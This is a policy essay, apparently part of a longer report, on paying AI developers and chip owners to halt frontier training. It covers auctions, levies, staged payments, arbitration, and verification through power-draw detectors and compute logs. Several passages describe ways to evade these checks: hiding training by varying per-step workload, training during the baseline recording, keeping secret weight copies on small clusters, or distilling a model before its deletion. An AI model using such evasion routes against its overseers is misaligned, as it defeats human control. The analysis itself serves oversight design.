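A reverse auction discourages owners from overstating their losses, provided that some bids will fail, as some did in Germany's first hard-coal auction. This is unlikely to work with frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and a government that wants them all to stop can't reject any bids. If it accepts only the lowest bids, it will stop the developers that are furthest behind.

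Auctions make more sense for chips, which have many more owners. A government could invite owners to bid for payment to destroy their chips, and rank the bids by price per unit of computing capacity. An owner who asks $6,000 for an old chip with a third of the capacity of an Nvidia H100 is asking $18,000 per H100, and loses to an owner who asks $15,000 for an H100. Fishing buybacks filled up with old boats, and this ranking would keep the fund from filling up with obsolete chips. The auction should accept only registered chips, since otherwise people would import chips to sell. The government should also fix the total capacity it will buy, so that owners can't all bid the maximum and win, as American farmers did.

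Funding compensation through a levy on the industry gives companies a reason to challenge their rivals' inflated claims. Suppose three developers share the cost of all compensation equally. If one inflates its claim by 30, each pays 10 more, so that developer gains 20 and its two rivals lose 10 each. If all three inflate their claims by 30, each receives 30 more and pays 30 more, so none of them gains.

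West Coast fishers accepted a levy because the remaining boats could catch more fish. After a general halt, no AI developer would be growing, so the levy would have to come from sales of existing models. That could raise enough if a pause keeps those models valuable for longer. But companies would pass some of the levy on to customers, who can't check anybody's claim. The levy would also have to be imposed by law, because a private arrangement would invite the same antitrust challenges as the payments to generic drug makers.

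### A ban that starts with the payment, and promises not to restart

If the law bans an activity on the day the payments begin, the people who were paid can't resume it and newcomers can't replace them. The German coal law banned new coal plants when it set up the auctions. The New England buyback had no such protection, and idle permits came back into use.

The ban has to cover everything that could replace the activity. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop training, fine-tuning and releasing the model that failed its tests, stop work on similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. A fund that paid only for halted pretraining would not cover most of this, so the developer could improve its existing model instead. Alaga and Schuett don't define what makes two models similar, so a contract would have to. Scher and colleagues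 would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, a tenth of their limit for new ones.

A national ban also doesn't bind foreign developers. In Gan's main example, a foreign rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, because it can no longer copy the leader's latest advances. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up within six months of an American pause. On either estimate, a government that pays for a five-year halt without an agreement with other countries would be paying for at least four years in which a foreign developer may be ahead.

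No-restart covenants are meant to prevent owners from taking the money and starting again. Participants in the Dutch livestock schemes may not keep the same kind of animal anywhere in the European Union. An AI fund could require a similar promise from the company, its founders and any shareholder it pays. But engineers the fund doesn't pay would not be bound, and they could start another AI company. Paying them to make the same promise would close this gap but attract more people into the field.

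Inspectors could probably track the people involved. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes within a year, because both have been used before and need no new technology.

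### Holding money back

Staged payments discourage owners from faking a closure or quietly restarting. The Dutch government holds back the last 20% until the farmer has demolished the barns. The amount that a payer must hold back depends on how likely it is to catch a cheat. Suppose a secret restart is worth *g* to the developer, inspectors would detect it with probability *d*, and the developer would then lose the remaining payment *W*. Cheating doesn't pay if

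*W* > *g*/*d*

If a restart is worth 50 to the company and the chance of detection is 50%, the payer must hold back 100 to deter it, or half of a payment of 200. If the chance is 10%, the payer would have to hold back 500, more than the whole payment. A clawback, which lets the payer recover money it has already handed over, can make up the difference, but only while the company still has the money, and a company that has closed and paid out its shareholders has little left.

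A payer can withhold enough money to deter cheating and still fail to catch many of those who cheat. Gan models a pause by two rival countries and finds that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make a secret restart unprofitable. At that detection rate, a country that restarted anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A payer worried about a single catastrophic restart should therefore spend more on inspection than deterrence alone requires.

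Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to police as it goes on. Each side keeps adding chips, so a rival that secretly restarts needs 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors would then have to detect violations at about twice the original rate. After about 19 months in the main example, monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the trend is plausible. A contract that pays equal instalments and budgets the same amount for inspection every year would be weakest at the end.

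### Who decides what a claim is worth

Independent valuation limits exaggerated claims because someone other than the claimant chooses the assumptions. The second calculation of RWE's losses could use market prices, but a cancelled AI model has no market price, so a valuer would depend heavily on the company's own forecasts and test results.

Arbitration can help if its rules discourage extreme claims. An arbitrator who splits the difference rewards them. If the regulator offers 300, a company that asks for 900 gets 600, and one that asks for 1,500 gets 900. If the arbitrator must instead choose one of the two figures, a company that asks for far too much will probably receive the regulator's 300.

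The Environmental Protection Agency oversaw the arbitration system that the Supreme Court accepted for pesticide makers, although the agency had used the companies' secrets itself. Musser thinks courts would be less likely to second-guess a figure set by an arbitrator. That would reduce the value of threatening to sue, which is part of what the German government paid RWE to give up.

The valuer still needs to see the evidence, which companies may withhold as trade secrets. Musser suggests that a regulator avoid promising secrecy when companies submit information to obtain a licence, so that the regulator can publish it later if necessary. Some scholars object that a government is not allowed to force a company to give up property in return for a licence. The objection should be weaker for a voluntary payment, since a company that wants to keep its secrets can choose not to apply.

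### Checking that training has stopped

Several of these rules work only if the payer can tell whether the developer has stopped. Inspectors would have to check that training runs have halted, that the chips are being used only as their owner says, and, if the developer was paid to delete the weights, that they are gone.

Large training runs make a data centre's power draw rise and fall in a rhythm, because thousands of chips work through a step, exchange results and then start the next one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that looks for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. When the operator wasn't trying to hide, it caught at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only varying the amount of work in each step by an extreme degree worked. This hid training in up to 73%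 of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs when it observed them for a full day. In small-scale training, this method also required roughly two to four times as much computation to get the same result.

Results from real hardware look even better. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a sensor measured the current flowing to AI chips for 23.4 hours. A program given data only from permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated training with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, there would be about a thousand a year, so a contract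 shouldn't cancel a payment because of a single alarm.

This method shares a flaw with HFC-23 credits, because the operator's past conduct sets the baseline. The program learns from a recording what permitted work looks like. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the program may accept training as normal. It can then miss forbidden training while raising no false alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips while making the recording.

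Power readings are also weak evidence of how much computation an operator has hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calls it an open question how tightly outside sensors can bound that amount. Sensors inside the chips would be more informative, but the operator controls the chips.

A different approach is to check the operator's records. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that inspectors repeat some of the work on hardware both sides trust. If inspectors repeat a random 1% of the logged jobs, and hiding a training run takes 300 false entries, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. However, Scher, who works at MIRI, and Thiergart say that a data centre both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

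Even small gaps in the logs matter. If 10,000 H100 chips run for 30 days and the logs account for 97% of their time, 216,000 chip-hours are missing. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that is enough for a training run of nearly 8 × 10²³ operations, just below the limit in their draft agreement. A second month with the same gap would bring the total well over the limit.

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, excludes undeclared chips from its scope. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A small cluster is of limited use for training, since 16 H100s would take two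 years to reach the draft agreement's limit. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer could do forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster and then use a large, monitored one for the main training run. Inspectors would have to review the training code at the large cluster for undeclared methods.

Most of these methods are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority needed years of research, and the power studies since then are an early part of that work. Until better methods exist, inspectors can verify that chips are switched off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching them off as a last resort because it also ends the income from running existing models. If a company earns $1 billion a month from a released model, each month with its chips off could add as much as $1 billion to its claim. Better sensors would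 reduce the compensation because the company could keep serving customers while inspectors checked that it wasn't training.

### The copy nobody can rule out

No method can establish that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that the weights a developer deletes are the ones it had been running. They can also watch the deletion and destroy the disks, but they can't determine from these steps whether an employee copied the file earlier.

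Researchers who delete training data face the same limit. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to remove particular examples from what a model has learned and record the procedure. The record covers one data store and does not establish that the examples are gone from backups, caches, saved versions of the model or other copies. Privacy researchers also treat the release of weights as irreversible. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) applies this to weights that a company has shared with a known partner, so a copy left from one old partnership could make a paid deletion worthless.

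A model's capabilities can also survive the deletion of its weights. Musser notes that someone who can observe a model's inputs and outputs can train a smaller model to imitate it for far less money. A developer could do this before deleting the original, then truthfully report the deletion.

The best protection is to prevent copying in the first place. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strict enough that the weights never leave a particular data centre, with inspectors monitoring the building. The security would have to withstand the developer's own staff as well as outside thieves. It would also have to be in place before anyone offers to pay, because a company that installs it later could already have made a copy. A fund could therefore pay for deletion only if the weights had been in monitored storage since training, which would exclude today's models.

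The payer could also pay for idle chips and halted training runs, which inspectors can check, but not for deleted weights. The 1963 nuclear test ban was limited in a similar way. According to War on the Rocks, its negotiators could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. How much uncertainty to accept was a political judgement on which the governments could not agree, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests.

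### What the rules cost

The strictest terms are not always the best, because each has a side effect. A cut-off favours incumbents. For the same project, a developer on the list expects 102 and a newcomer expects 42, so investors have a reason to back the established company even if the newcomer is more careful. Someone might also buy a failing company just for its place on the list. The fund could reduce both problems by keeping payments low and cancelling a company's place when its owner changes.

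A levy needs a regulator that can audit the companies and make them pay on time, and this did not happen at first on the West Coast. An AI regulator would have to do this while it oversaw a halt and a few very large companies contested each bill.

Low payments can cause developers to rush to release models before a ban. Suppose a developer has spent 50 on a half-finished model and needs another 50 to complete it. If it can release the model before the ban and earn 130, finishing it nets 80, more than a refund of 50, so the developer will hurry. If the model would earn only 60, finishing it nets 10, so the developer takes the refund. A refund of sunk costs therefore stops the rush only for projects that would have lost money overall. To stop the profitable ones, the government has to pay more or let the ban take effect at once.

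Low payments also invite lawsuits. A company that is offered 100 may believe it has lost 300. If accepting the offer means giving up the right to sue, and legal costs are small, the company will sue if it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in three. The law is unsettled enough for a company to convince itself of that. A clear statute with an arbitration process would probably save more money than a lower offer.

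### An outline scheme

| Rule | What it mainly blocks | Where governments or courts used it | How it could fail for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Entry | HFC-23 credits | The government waives it for a dangerous newcomer |
| Capped baseline | Growth in scale | Dutch livestock farms | Chips and methods change within months |
| Sunk cost only | Entry, claims for lost profit | German nuclear plants | Failed projects collect refunds |
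| Reverse auction | Overstated losses | German hard-coal plants | There are too few developers |
| Industry levy | Overstated losses | West Coast trawlers | A general halt leaves little income to tax |
| Ban with payment | Entry, slippage | German coal plants | Developers abroad carry on |
| No-restart covenant | Slippage | Dutch livestock farms | Unpaid staff start a new company |
| Staged payment | False closures, restarts | Dutch livestock farms | Inspectors rarely catch a cheat |
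| Independent valuation | Exaggeration | American pesticide data | The company holds the evidence |

A government could combine these rules as follows:

1. It bans training above a set limit from the day it announces the scheme. Only companies, projects and chips on record six months earlier qualify for payment.
2. It refunds what a developer spent on a halted run and has not recovered, minus anything the developer can reuse. It never pays more than an arbitrator thinks the model would have earned.
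3. It buys surplus registered chips by auction and destroys them under inspection.
4. It recovers part of the cost through a levy on sales of existing models.
5. It pays a fifth of each refund at once and the rest over several years, as long as inspectors find no violation. Founders and shareholders who take the money promise not to start or finance another frontier developer.
6. It requires developers to keep the weights of their most capable models in monitored storage, and pays nothing for deleting them.

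Under these terms, the firm in the running example has no reason to build a system in order to be stopped. The system would earn 60, so the refund can't exceed 60 even for a company on the list. A listed company's expected return falls from 102 to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 60, below the cost of 100. A newcomer still expects 42.

The scheme's weakest point is a hidden copy of the weights on unregistered chips. The scheme wouldn't pay a developer for making one, but the developer could still use it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and inspectors would struggle to find a cluster of fewer than 100 chips. If they had a 2% chance of finding a copy worth 50 to the developer, the government would have to hold back 2,500, or 25 times what the system cost to build, to make keeping the copy unprofitable.
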